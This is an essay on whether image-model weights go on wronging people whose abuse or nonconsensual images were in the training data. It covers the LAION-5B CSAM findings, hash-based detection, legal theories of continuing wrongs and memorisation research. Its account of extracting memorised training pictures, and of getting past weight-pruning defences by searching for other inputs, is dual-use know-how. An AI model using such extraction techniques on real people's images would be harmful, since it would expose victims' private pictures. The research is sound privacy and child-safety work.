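# Whether AI model weights continue to wrong people whose images were misused in training

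## What it would mean for a trained model to wrong someone

Image-generating models turn written descriptions into pictures. Developers train them on very large collections of photographs, gathered mostly from the web. Some of those collections have included child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is images or video of the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. Others have included nonconsensual intimate images, which are sexual images made or shared without the consent of the person in them, or faces that companies collected without asking. Once someone notices such pictures, the maintainers of a collection can delete them, but models already trained on it usually stay in use. Whether such a model goes on wronging the people in the pictures, and what would end the wrong if it does, are questions for moral philosophy as well as for courts, regulators and engineers.

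Suppose a woman learns that a photograph of her, which an abuser took when she was a child, was among the images used to train a popular image model. The maintainers delete the photograph from the training set and apologise to her. Anyone can still download the model, and she says that it is still wronging her. Something close to this has happened. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) reports that links to such material were found in LAION-5B, a widely used dataset of five billion captioned images. Its maintainers later cleaned it, but many older models trained on unfiltered data are still easy to obtain.

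### How training changes the weights

An image model is essentially a long list of numbers called weights. They determine how the model behaves, and copying them copies the model. When training starts, the weights are random and the model can produce only static. Training then corrects them a little at a time.

The training program takes a picture and its caption from the set and adds random noise to the picture. The model receives the noisy version and estimates what noise the program added. The program compares the estimate with the true noise, works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and shifts each weight a tiny amount in that direction. It then moves on to the next picture. In practice it handles pictures in batches and averages the shifts. In symbols, the model receives ax + bε, where x is the picture, ε is the noise, and a and b fix how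 strong the noise is. If its estimate is ε̂, the error is E = |ε̂ − ε|², and each weight w becomes w − η ∂E/∂w, where η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

The program needs the picture x only while it computes the error. The picture can then be deleted, and its effect on the model is a small change to every weight, for example from 0.41270 to 0.41268. To make a new image, the trained model starts from pure noise and removes some at each step, guided by the words of the request, as Ó Ciardha and colleagues explain. It does not use the training files.

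So when the maintainers delete the woman's photograph from the dataset, the weights do not change. The weights are in a separate file, and strangers may hold thousands of copies of it. Developers cannot simply subtract the changes her photograph made to the weights, because they do not normally record those changes, and every later change built on them. Training again on a clean dataset would remove the photograph's influence, but it would require repeating the whole process.

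### Harm, wrong and continuing wrong

Strictly speaking, model weights cannot wrong anyone, because they are a list of numbers. *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis* (Healey 2017) treats wronging as something one agent does to another, which is also the ordinary sense of the word. The claim that the weights still wrong someone must therefore be short for the claim that she is wronged by the company that hosts the file, the firm that sells access to it, or the user who runs it.

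It also has to be a claim about wronging people, which is different from harming them. Harming people means setting back their interests, while wronging them means violating a claim they hold. Healey borrows a case from the philosopher Arthur Ripstein in which a stranger lets himself into your house while you are out, naps in your bed in clean pyjamas and a hairnet, and leaves everything as it was. He has wronged you even though you lose nothing. People can also be harmed without being wronged. In another of Ripstein's examples, which Fornaroli repeats in *Corrective Duties/Corrective Justice*, a shopper buys the last milk in the shop. That may spoil your plans, but it violates no claim of yours.

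The nap is a problem for what Healey calls the injury hypothesis, the view that an act can wrong you only by going against some interest of yours. He argues that interests can also matter by shaping what we may expect of others. Because people care about privacy and about control over their homes, they can reasonably reject a rule that lets strangers use their beds, and so they may legitimately expect strangers to stay out. Whoever breaks that expectation wrongs them, whether or not the particular act harms them. If this is right, the woman does not have to show that the model has made her life worse. She may well be able to show it, because Ó Ciardha and colleagues think that the known effects of circulating abuse images, including shame, anxiety and symptoms of post-traumatic stress, are almost certain to persist where people use AI tools to multiply or alter those images. But a survivor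 who never heard of the model could have the same claim against the people who keep it.

A person whose images were misused needs to show that the wrong is still going on, and lasting pain is not enough to show that. Under the United Nations text on the responsibility of states, a breach that consists of a finished act happens when the state performs the act, even if the effects last, whereas a continuing breach extends over time. For example, a torture victim may suffer for decades after the breach has ended.

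A continuing wrong differs from a past wrong with lasting effects. A man who steals a photograph of you and keeps it in a drawer wrongs you every day, because he has no right to keep it and could give it back. If another man breaks your window and never repairs it, he has broken it only once, though the rain comes in for years and he still owes you a window.

The Court of Queen's Bench decided a case like the broken window example in *Clegg v Dearden* (1848). A mine owner had dug past his boundary and left a hole in the neighbouring mine, through which water later poured. The court held him liable for breaking in but not for leaving the hole open, although the damage continued. The drawer example falls under detinue, the tort of keeping another person's goods after a proper demand for their return. In a 1963 judgment that the Supreme Court of Jamaica has quoted, Lord Justice Diplock contrasted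 detinue with the single wrongful act of converting someone's goods to one's own use. Detinue begins when the holder refuses to return the goods and continues until he gives them back.

Many real cases fall between the two. In the Colorado Supreme Court's *Hoery v. United States* (2003), solvents from an air force base had spread under a man's house. The base had stopped using them in 1994. He sued in 1998, and the time limit was two years. The government argued that its wrongful act had ended in 1994 and that the chemicals still in the ground were only the resulting damage. The majority held that failing to remove the chemicals was part of the wrong, which would last as long as they stayed. Two justices dissented, and American courts remain divided. Rhymes explains that some ask only whether the contamination is still there, while others require continued misconduct of the kind that caused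 it.

These are property cases, and they apply to a person's image only by analogy. The analogy is also incomplete because the solvents were in Hoery's ground, while the weights are on the developer's servers. To use the Colorado reasoning, the woman has to identify something of hers that the model intrudes upon or holds.

### Five claims

She could mean any of five things:

1. The model contains her image.
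2. The model can depict her.
3. Developers made the model from her image without her consent.
4. Other people are profiting from a wrong against her.
5. The model's holder refuses her request to put things right.

A model contains her image only if someone can get that photograph, or something very close to it, back out of the weights, which engineers call memorisation. Every picture in the training set influenced the weights, but that influence alone does not make the weights a copy of the picture. Experiments can test whether a model has memorised a particular picture, and the answer can differ for two pictures in the same set. If the model has memorised hers, whoever has the weights has her photograph, just as they would if it were in a drawer. They may not know this, but Ripstein holds that even a blameless act can violate another person's right, as an accidental trespass does. Their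 ignorance would therefore bear on how much to blame them, not on whether she has a claim.

A model can produce a person's face even if her photograph was not in its original training data. For example, a user may have added her likeness later by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, chosen set of images. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite reports of AI imagery that shows the likenesses of past victims, including children who are now safe from their abusers. Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, argues that making a sexual image in which someone is identifiable wrongs that person unless she consents, even if the scene never took place. Benn thinks likeness matters only together with some causal link to the person, so a chance resemblance would not be enough.

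Benn's argument is about producing an image, however, and a model that could produce one has not yet done so. A pencil can be used to depict her too, so the holder wrongs her before anyone requests an image only if the model's ability is specific to her, like a stencil of her face, and it is wrong to keep or hand out such a stencil. Otherwise, the user who makes the picture wrongs her, and the holder is at most complicit, meaning responsible for the user's wrong by contributing to it.

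The historical claim, that developers made the model from her image without her consent, is often the easiest to establish. It requires that her photograph was in the training set and that she did not consent, and a child cannot consent. The harder condition is that her connection to the photograph survives training. Benn thinks an image can be "of" someone through what she calls a material connection as well as through likeness. For example, a blurred photograph of you from the neck down is still of you. She argues that editing does not break the connection, though enough editing might. If an artist takes one pixel from your photograph to set a skin colour, the connection is perhaps too weak for your consent to matter. Benn does not say where the line falls, and a picture that was one of billions in training and changed each weight only slightly may be closer to the pixel than to the blurred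 photograph.

*Evaluation without Generation* (2026) presents a method for detecting models specialised for CSAM without generating any images. The work involved training on adult sexual content from the internet. The researchers screened that content for CSAM, but they acknowledged that nonconsensual images could remain in it and that any such presence, "regardless of scale", can cause trauma. This claim about harm supports the view that training on the pictures wrongs the people in them, but it does not show that the wrong continues after training ends.

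Profit is different because a company can profit every day. For the claim to hold, someone must be gaining from the model, the gain must come from the wrong against her, and she must be entitled to object to the gain even if she loses nothing. English courts have accepted something like the last condition for goods. In *Hillesden Securities Ltd v Ryjack* (1983), the Queen's Bench Division held that an owner can recover a hire charge from someone who used the owner's profit-earning goods for his own benefit, as well as the goods or their value. In an earlier case, a court awarded damages over portable switchboards that the owner would not have used anyway.

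The gain is hard to trace. The defendant in 1952 had whole switchboards, whereas the company would have earned almost exactly as much from the model without her photograph. But the same is true of every other victim in the set, and it would be strange if the company owed nothing to each of them because it had used so many. That seems right, but it leaves open how much the company owes any one of them.

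The claim about refusal applies only if someone has made a request, the holder has received it and could act on it, and the holder's response amounts to a refusal, even if it isn't explicit. In one case, the Jamaican transport authority had lawfully seized Marlon Parker's vehicle, and he visited repeatedly to ask for it. The trial judge found that "sending him hither, thither and yon" was tantamount to a refusal. In *The Transport Authority v Marlon Parker* (2026), the Jamaica Court of Appeal stated the general rule that once the person entitled to the goods has demanded them, failing to return them without lawful excuse is enough, and the claimant doesn't have to prove a deliberate refusal. Someone who acquired the weights innocently could be in the authority's position, because detinue can arise even where the original taking was lawful.

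But a refusal wrongs her only if the holder owes her what she asks for, and philosophers disagree about why anyone owes repair after a wrong. Fornaroli sets out two accounts. Ripstein and others hold that a right survives its own violation, so the wrongdoer must give back what the right protected, or a substitute. John Gardner held that the reasons behind the original duty survive, so the wrongdoer must do the next best thing. If you promised to take your children to the beach today and didn't, you should take them at the earliest opportunity. Fornaroli finds both accounts inadequate. If you can't take the children tomorrow and buy them a present instead, you do it because you broke the promise, which suggests that the breach creates a reason of its own.

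For the woman, Gardner's account would favour whatever comes closest to never having used her photograph, which might mean withdrawing the model. On Fornaroli's account, apology or compensation might be enough. Either way, the response has to reach her. Jonker (2020), in *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, argues that the person owed a duty is the proper recipient of apology and redress, and has the power to forgive. A company that cleans its dataset without telling her has given her neither apology nor redress.

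### The weights as a trace

The government's argument in Colorado is a serious case against her. An abuser took the photograph, other people shared it, and a developer copied it into a training set and ran the training program. These were all acts, and several were grave wrongs, but all of them are over. The weights are the product of the last act. If every lasting product of a wrong were itself a continuing wrong, hardly any wrong would end. For example, a road on which a contractor once used an hour of forced labour would wrong the labourer for as long as it was in use.

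Someone who thinks the wrong is complete can still say that the developer owes the person pictured a great deal. But on this view the time limit for suing has started to run, and a single settlement can close the matter. In *Clegg v Dearden*, the neighbouring company had already received an arbitrator's award for the digging, and the court held that it could not recover again for later flooding. This view also implies that someone who downloads the model next year does nothing to her. If the wrong continues, each day gives her a fresh complaint, and the remedy has to include stopping it.

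Developers might also invoke an exception in the Colorado law. Courts there treat seepage from irrigation ditches and disturbance from railways as permanent, one-off injuries, because ditches and railways are useful structures meant to last. An image model may be useful too, but the exception covers only structures built with lawful authority, and a developer who trained on abuse images, even unknowingly, would have trouble showing it had that authority.

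The trace argument is strongest against the claim that developers made the model from her image, since that happened in the past. It is weaker against the claims about profit and refusal, because selling access and turning down a request happen now, though her opponents can answer that neither is wrong unless she already has some claim over the weights. It does not answer the claim that the model contains her image, because if someone can recover the photograph from the file, whoever keeps the file is keeping the photograph.

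## LAION-5B: abuse images found after the models were released

The best-known case of abuse images in training data is LAION-5B, the dataset used to train early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Even in this case, a survivor usually cannot find out whether her photograph was in the training set, which she has to know before she can say that developers made a model from her image.

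In 2022, the German non-profit LAION assembled LAION-5B, an index of about 5.85 billion pictures on the public web. The index holds no pictures itself. LAION took the pictures' addresses from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, along with the descriptions that web authors write for people who cannot see the pictures. A machine-learning model removed pairs in which the text plainly did not fit the picture. Each remaining entry gives a link, a caption, the picture's size and some automatic estimates, including the probability that the picture is "unsafe", which mostly means sexual. To train on LAION-5B, developers run a program that downloads whatever is at the links that day.

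When the abuse images came to light, LAION (2023) pointed out that it offers only links to images. But David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the misuse of online technology, said in 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023) that anyone who had used those links to download the full dataset possessed abuse images unless they had taken extraordinary precautions.

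In 2021 LAION's lead engineer wrote in a public chat that it had tried to remove abuse images, but "there's no guarantee all of them are out". LAION had relied on keywords and its own image classifier. Thiel told Justin Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that with help from a child safety organisation LAION could have caught every picture already on a hash list. Such a list holds digital fingerprints of known abuse images, which let people find copies without viewing them. The developers who trained on LAION-5B may not have known what was in it, but LAION could have run this check and did not.

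### Checking pictures without seeing them

Viewing or searching for child sexual abuse images is a federal crime in the United States, so people who suspected that LAION-5B contained them had only anecdotes. Thiel began work in September 2023, after an outsider reported suspicious entries and could not get anyone to act. For *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), Thiel combined several ways of checking, and his team never looked at the abuse images, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

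Thiel started with the entries that LAION's own classifier had rated most likely to be unsafe. He sent their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches each picture, computes a fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. The fingerprints are perceptual, so a small change to the picture does not prevent a match. He passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may lawfully look at the images, so that they could remove false matches.

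LAION-5B stores a numerical summary of every picture, and pictures with similar subjects have similar numbers. Thiel then looked up the nearest neighbours of each confirmed picture and submitted those to PhotoDNA as well. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that in one part of the dataset, 27 matches led to 2,773 further candidates, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA recognised 88 of them, comprising 43 different pictures, some of which appeared up to eight times.

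PhotoDNA can recognise only pictures that someone has already reported. To look for unreported ones, Thiel ran the unmatched candidates through a classifier built by Thorn, a child-protection non-profit, and sent the highest-scoring ones to the Canadian Centre. He also obtained a list of exact fingerprints from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives reports of abuse images in the United States, and compared it with the fingerprints in the dataset's records. This comparison requires no downloads, so it works even for pictures that have gone offline. But it misses altered copies, because changing any detail of a picture completely changes its exact fingerprint.

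### 1,008, 1,679 or more than 3,000

The press reported several totals. Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside bodies validated 1,008 of them. Fortune (2023) led with the larger number and other outlets chose the smaller one, so headlines about "thousands" and "a thousand" describe the same findings. The phrase "many hundreds" in Thiel's abstract covers only images that were already known. David (2023), in *AI image training dataset found to include child sexual abuse imagery*, reported at least 1,679, which matches neither of the study's totals and may come from an intermediate stage of the checking.

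All of these figures are counts of entries. Some pictures appeared more than once and one child may be in many pictures, so nobody knows how many children they show. Thiel also came across many intimate pictures of adults shared without consent, but he treated them as a separate problem and did not count them.

Thiel's gut feeling was that the true number of abuse images was two to five times what he had found. His team examined about 32 million entries, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, which is roughly 0.5% of the dataset. About 30% of the links he checked were dead, and he expected abuse images to disappear from the web faster than other pictures.

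LAION came to the opposite view. In 2024 it compared the dataset with a list from Thiel and more than 16 million fingerprints from the Canadian Centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline for reporting abuse images. It found 2,236 distinct matches, including the 1,008. LAION (2024) calls 2,236 an upper bound, because many of the links were probably dead by then, and says this figure refutes claims of many thousands.

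LAION's count of 2,236 links is closer to a minimum for the number of abuse images that models learned from. A dead link is no danger to someone who downloads the dataset today, but the image may well have been there when a developer downloaded it in 2022. LAION also used exact fingerprints, which miss altered copies, and no list contains images that nobody has reported.

### Which of them Stable Diffusion learned from

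Stability AI paid for much of the work on Stable Diffusion, which came out in 2022 with weights that anyone could download. When 404 Media asked about Thiel's findings, a Stability AI spokesperson said that the study concerned LAION-5B as a whole, while the company had trained its models on a filtered subset. The spokesperson added that another company, Runway, had released version 1.5.

The point about subsets is fair. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) traces the earliest versions to LAION-Aesthetics, a set of images chosen by a program that predicts how attractive people will find a picture. The description of the first generation of models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, mentions subsets of the English part of LAION-5B. The English part is about two fifths of the whole. LAION found 1,714 entries that matched Thiel's fingerprints, and 788 of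 them were in the English part. If the description is complete, more than half of the matches were outside these models' training data.

It is still very unlikely that the developers missed all of the others. If they had picked one English entry in ten at random, the chance of avoiding all 788 would be 0.9 to the power of 788, or practically zero. They did not pick at random, and a preference for attractive pictures might have excluded some. But Thiel told Hendrix that the first models were trained on a broad cross-section of the dataset, including the pictures rated unsafe, and almost all the matches were in that category. The pictures were also probably still online when the developers downloaded them. LAION computed its fingerprints in early 2023, after the first versions of Stable Diffusion were out, so the pictures it matched were online at least until then.

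Partnership on AI (2024), in a case study on Thorn, states as fact that version 1.5's training data included abuse images. That is a reasonable conclusion about the model, but it doesn't tell any one survivor whether her picture was among them. The developers could tell her if they had kept a record of what they downloaded. This is even harder to find out for later models. The published description of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, from 2024, says only that Stability AI used "a wide variety of data", including synthetic data and filtered public data. Thiel could audit LAION-5B only because its makers had published it, and he suspects that closed models have the same problem to varying degrees.

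### The dataset and the model after 2023

LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023, the day before Thiel's report came out, and urged everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it. Cleaning carried a risk, because anyone who compared an old version with a new one could see which links had been removed. Thiel at first hoped to remove the bad entries but came to think that the datasets should be scrapped or thoroughly rebuilt.

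On 30 August 2024 LAION released a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion entries. LAION removed the 2,236 matches along with some 65 million other entries, to keep people from finding the abuse images by comparing the two versions. A stricter edition left out 176 million entries, including most of the sexual material.

But the models already trained on the old version did not change. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm was in the models and that, nine days after his report, he knew of no platform that had removed one. His report had advised people to stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 where feasible, unless someone had added safety measures. When the clean dataset appeared, he praised LAION but told the Associated Press that the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training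 source, researchers say*.

That same week, Runway removed version 1.5 from its Hugging Face page. People had downloaded it there more than six million times in the previous month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). The article's reporters had been asking platforms why they hosted the model. Another platform, Civitai, kept it. A spokesperson said that Civitai did not know what the training data was and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

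The model remained available after Runway withdrew it. In 2026 Hugging Face was still hosting a copy that someone else had uploaded, and people who had downloaded the model earlier still had copies that Runway could not recall.

Civitai's answer comes close to the refusal described earlier, in which the holder of a model turns down a victim's request to put things right. Civitai gave it eight months after Thiel's report, when ignorance of the training data was no longer much of an excuse. But it was answering journalists. A survivor who got the same reply to her own request would have a stronger complaint, although the platform could still say that she had not shown her picture was in the training set.

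### What the abuse images added

Before Thiel's report, according to Fortune, anti-abuse researchers thought that image models produced abuse imagery only by combining what they had learned from adult pornography with what they had learned from ordinary pictures of children. Image models learn from captioned pictures what the things named in the captions look like, and they can often combine two of those things in one picture even if they never saw them together. This ability is called compositional generalisation.

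Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with harmless subjects in *Position*. They trained models on pictures of blond people and of people in glasses, but left out every picture of a blond person in glasses. Given enough training pictures, the models could still produce blond people in glasses.

Removing abuse images, even perfectly, would therefore not be enough. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested the more drastic measure of removing children from the training data altogether, again using glasses as a stand-in. The best automatic method found 94% of the pictures of children, and models trained on the remaining data could still produce a child in glasses, though less readily. They also describe an earlier project that removed all people from the data. The resulting model could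 not depict people at all, which solves the problem but makes the model much less useful.

The direct way to measure how much the abuse images in LAION-5B affected the models trained on it would be to train two models on the same data, one with the images and one without, and compare what they produce. Kale and colleagues explain why researchers cannot do this. Developers generally may not hold or train on the images, and in the United States they may not generate new ones. Hotlines may hold the images but not generate them. Police forces are allowed to do both but may lack the money or expertise.

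Without that experiment, there is only informed judgement. Thiel, quoted by 404 Media, said the images do not necessarily change a model's output drastically beyond what it could do by combining concepts, but that they probably have some influence. He was more worried about pictures that appear many times, because repetition reinforces the images of particular victims. Whether a model can reproduce such a picture is a separate question.

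Developers who train a model on a survivor's picture without her consent wrong her, even if the model could have produced abuse imagery without it. If she says that the picture gave the model this ability, the model's owner has a serious reply, which is that the model could have had it anyway. But that reply doesn't answer her complaint that the developers used the picture without her consent.

The IEEE Spectrum article goes much further. It claims that using Stable Diffusion 1.5 "inherently revictimizes" the children in its training data, even if the user asks for something benign. If so, every landscape the model produces wrongs them again. The article doesn't argue for this, and it is hard to believe, because any one abuse image has almost no influence on a landscape. The claim is more plausible when someone uses the model to make sexual pictures, which the abuse images could have influenced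 more, although nobody has measured how much.

Survivors may also object to the use of their pictures regardless of how much the pictures contributed to the model. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre told 404 Media that he imagined survivors would be disgusted to learn of it, though probably not surprised. Kale and colleagues recommend that AI companies ask survivors what they think about partly cleaned data.

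### Family photographs in the same dataset

In 2024 Human Rights Watch found ordinary family photographs of Brazilian and Australian children in LAION-5B. Its researcher Hye Jung Han sent LAION 399 links, 41 in a first report and 358 in a second. LAION says only some led to private information about children and none led to anything illegal, but it removed all the links that matched.

A hash list could not have found these photographs, because nobody fingerprints family pictures to suppress them, so someone had to look for them. There must be many more. Creţu and colleagues estimate that a filter that misses 6% of the pictures of children would leave millions of them in datasets of this size, which implies tens of millions before filtering.

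The children in the ordinary training photographs were not abused, and a parent may have posted the picture willingly. But a parent who shares a photograph with relatives has not agreed to its use in training an image model, and the child has not agreed to anything. Image models can also combine concepts they learned separately, which is called compositional generalisation, so ordinary pictures of children can help a model generate abuse imagery. No parent could have foreseen this. Because there are so many ordinary pictures, they may have contributed more to this ability than the abuse images did.

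A survivor has a stronger complaint than the other children in the dataset, because her photograph exists only through a crime against her, and no developer had any right to keep it, let alone train on it. Her complaint can't rest solely on her picture having helped give the model this ability, since every child in the dataset could say the same.

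## Whether an image model contains the pictures it was trained on

A survivor's complaint would be much stronger if the model still contained her photograph, because everyone with a copy of the weights would also be keeping the photograph. A model retains almost none of the pictures in a large training set, but researchers have learned a good deal about which ones it does retain.

### Two bytes per picture

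The weights of an early version of Stable Diffusion take up about four gigabytes, or four billion bytes. The developers drew on the English part of LAION-5B, which has more than two billion entries. If the file were divided equally among the pictures, each would get about two bytes, while an ordinary photograph on the web takes up something like 100,000. Two bytes have only 65,536 possible values, too few to give each picture its own serial number.

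Stability AI's expert made the same comparison when Getty Images, a photo agency, sued the company in London. According to Kangxin's *Getty Images v Stability*, one training dataset was about 220 terabytes and the weights were 3.44 gigabytes. The dataset was about 64,000 times as large as the weights, and no compression method can shrink photographs that much and then restore them.

The amount of storage the model has per picture depends on how one counts the pictures. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) puts the training set at 160 million pictures, which would give each one about 22 bytes. That is enough for a short phrase of text, so the model cannot hold most of the pictures.

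But a low average does not rule out exceptions. The same four gigabytes could hold 40,000 photographs of ordinary size if they held nothing else. Those photographs would be 0.002% of the two billion images, and the average would still be two bytes per image.

Training retains more detail from some pictures than from others. Ten thousand different photographs of dogs push the weights towards what dogs have in common, while the details of each photograph, such as the pattern on one carpet, mostly cancel out. But if one photograph appears hundreds of times, retaining its carpet pattern reduces the model's error. Duplicates are common in web data. Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2023), in *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B*, estimated that about 700 million of that collection's pictures, or 30%, were duplicates.

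### Getting training pictures back out

Nasr and colleagues, who worked at Google, DeepMind and three universities, tested whether repeated pictures really do end up in the weights. They first had to decide what counts as getting a picture back. A generated picture hardly ever matches a photograph in every pixel, so they measured the distance between the two:

ℓ(a, b) = √( Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the values of the two pictures at the same point, on a scale from 0 to 1, and d is the number of values in each picture. Identical pictures have a distance of 0, and resaving a picture at medium quality changes it by about 0.02. The researchers counted a training picture as extracted if they could obtain an image within 0.15 of it from the model without starting from the picture itself.

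The 2023 paper "Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" tested version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion, from 2022. The researchers expected the model to be most likely to reproduce pictures that were repeated in its training set, so they took the 350,000 most duplicated ones and generated 500 images from the caption of each, 175 million in all. Each generation starts from fresh random noise, so one caption normally leads to 500 different pictures. Where many of the 500 were nearly the same, the researchers suspected that the model had memorised a picture and compared the results with the training set.

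Of the 350,000 pictures, 94 met the definition. When the researchers also checked the most likely candidates by eye, the total rose to 109. One was the Wikipedia portrait of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, which the model reproduced at a distance of 0.031 from the original. Photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject made up 58% of the cases, and most of the rest were products, logos and posters.

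Most of the recovered pictures had appeared at least 100 times in the training set, and the researchers found very few that had appeared less often. They acknowledge that their search was bound to favour repeated pictures, because those were the ones they looked for. Nearly all of the more than one thousand extracted pictures reported in the abstract came from small models that the researchers trained themselves on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures. These models yielded 1,280 pictures, or 2.5% of the set. A set of tens of thousands of pictures leaves far more room in the weights for each one than a much larger set would.

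The team also tested whether the models had memorised pictures that appear only once in the training set, choosing those least like the rest. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of its 10,000 most unusual pictures. Imagen, a larger Google model that the public could not use at the time, reproduced 3 out of 500. It also reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated pictures. That is a much higher rate than Stable Diffusion's 109 in 350,000, but the two rates are not directly comparable, because most of those 350,000 pictures were repeated less often than the top 1,000. The researchers attributed the difference between the models to Imagen having more weights, longer training and a smaller training set.

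### A picture that appears eight times

The Stanford study of LAION-5B found abuse pictures that appeared up to eight times, far short of a hundred. Eight is not unusual. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022) reports that a typical picture appeared 11.6 times in LAION-Aesthetics, the subset used to train the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion.

The same study's researchers concluded that when the model replicated a training picture, that picture tended to be more duplicated than usual. They also generated a thousand pictures and looked up the closest training picture to each. These closest matches typically appeared only 3.1 times, which seems to tell against the importance of repetition. But most generated pictures are new, and the closest match to a new picture isn't a source that the model has copied.

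Nasr and colleagues recovered about one in 3,200 of the most duplicated pictures. If abuse pictures came back at the same rate, we would expect roughly 0.7 memorised pictures among the 2,236 entries that LAION matched. That is probably too high, because abuse pictures were repeated much less and some of the entries were outside the English part. However, the experiment must have missed some memorised pictures.

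The count of eight is also a minimum, because Thiel could count only the copies that were still online. According to MediaPost, it comes from the multilingual part of the dataset. But Stable Diffusion's first versions were trained on the English part, and there is no public count of how often each abuse picture appeared there.

Even so, Stable Diffusion very probably does not contain an abuse picture that appeared a few times in its training data. Researchers generally aren't allowed to test this by trying to generate the picture, so the evidence has to come from portraits, logos and advertisements. There is less reason for confidence about a model like Imagen, which has more weights and was trained on fewer pictures.

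Even a small chance that a company's weights contain a photograph matters when the photograph shows the abuse of a child. If the chance is one in several thousand, the company is taking a risk with the child's photograph, which may well be wrong, but it would be a stretch to say that the company is keeping it.

If a model is trained on eight different pictures of one child, rather than eight copies of the same picture, it might learn what she looks like without memorising any of them. Nasr and colleagues give a harmless example. When they requested a photograph of Barack Obama, Stable Diffusion produced an easily recognisable one, but they did not count it as extracted because it was not close to any picture in the training set.

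### Newer models, and where a memorised picture sits

The extraction experiment is almost four years old, and developers have since learned to remove duplicates before training. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) say in *Finding Dori* that newer models memorise less as a result. But they also say that Stable Diffusion 1.4 is the only model with a comprehensive public list of memorised pictures, so they studied 500 captions from that list. The belief that current models memorise little therefore rests mostly on how developers now prepare their data, and outsiders can hardly check that belief where the training set is secret.

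Besides repetition, very specific captions can lead a model to memorize a picture, and *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) lists them among the main drivers that earlier researchers found. Thousands of pictures fit the words "a dog on a beach", but a caption that is just one person's full name may go with a single portrait, so the model learns to produce that portrait whenever it is given the name.

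Fine-tuning uses so few images that the weights may have room to store them. One popular method leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) cites evidence that the larger this addition is, the more it memorises. Suppose the additional weights take up 100 megabytes and someone trains them on twenty photographs of one woman. That is five megabytes per photograph, which is more than most photographs need. The file's holder therefore can't argue that it is too small to contain the photographs, though this doesn't prove that it does contain them.

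A model may also memorise only part of a picture. *TACO* (2026) distinguishes global memorisation, in which the model reproduces a whole training image, from local memorisation, in which it reproduces one region while the rest varies between attempts. Local memorisation is easy to overlook because the picture as a whole is new. To find it, *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) looks for areas that the model has only one way of filling in. The person pictured might be wronged if the memorised region is her face, but not if it is a sofa.

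Engineers once hoped that each memorised picture was stored in a small group of weights, which they could set to zero to remove it. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested two such methods. The untreated model reproduced 98% of the memorised pictures from their captions. The first method cut this to 20% and the second to zero. The researchers, who already had the pictures, then searched for other inputs that would reproduce them. But with those inputs, the model reproduced 99% of the pictures after the first method and 72% after the second. The same search recovered none of a comparison group of pictures that the model had not memorised.

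The pictures had therefore stayed in the weights, and the treatment had only cut the link between caption and picture. The two methods also picked out different weights for the same picture. Under one method, setting ten times as many weights to zero removed the pictures but badly damaged the model's ability to make other images. The researchers removed the pictures without such damage only when they retrained all the weights.

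No single part of a model's file corresponds to a particular training photograph, so a company cannot delete the photograph as it would delete a file from a folder. It also cannot show that the photograph is gone by typing in the caption and getting a different image.

### Two rulings in one week

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled a week apart on whether a model's weights can be a copy of its training data, and they seemed to disagree.

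The London case, the High Court's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), began as a broad challenge to the training of Stable Diffusion on Getty's photographs. Getty withdrew a key part of its claim during the trial because it had no evidence that Stability AI had trained the model in the United Kingdom (Tobitt, 2025). The remaining claim was about bringing the finished model into the country. British law forbids importing or dealing in an article that is an "infringing copy", and Getty argued that the model was one.

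Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an article can be intangible, such as a downloadable file, but held that an infringing copy has to be a copy. She found that the weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" and were purely the product of patterns learned in training (quoted in Barry Sookman, 2025). Getty had argued that the model became an infringing copy as soon as Stability AI made it, because making it involved copying Getty's pictures. She called this "entirely misconceived". Mondaq reports that she held that a model does not become an infringing copy merely because developers exposed its weights to infringing copies.

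In the Munich case, GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs. Users needed only to ask for a song's text or refrain by its title. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the judges ruled out coincidence because the texts were so long and complex. Both sides accepted that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics.

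OpenAI objected that GEMA had not identified any specific data in the model as the lyrics. The court held that GEMA did not have to. It found that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models" (translated in Taylor Wessing 2025) and that it did not need to decide how memorisation works. CMS explains that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many weights, but this made no difference because the model could still reproduce them recognisably.

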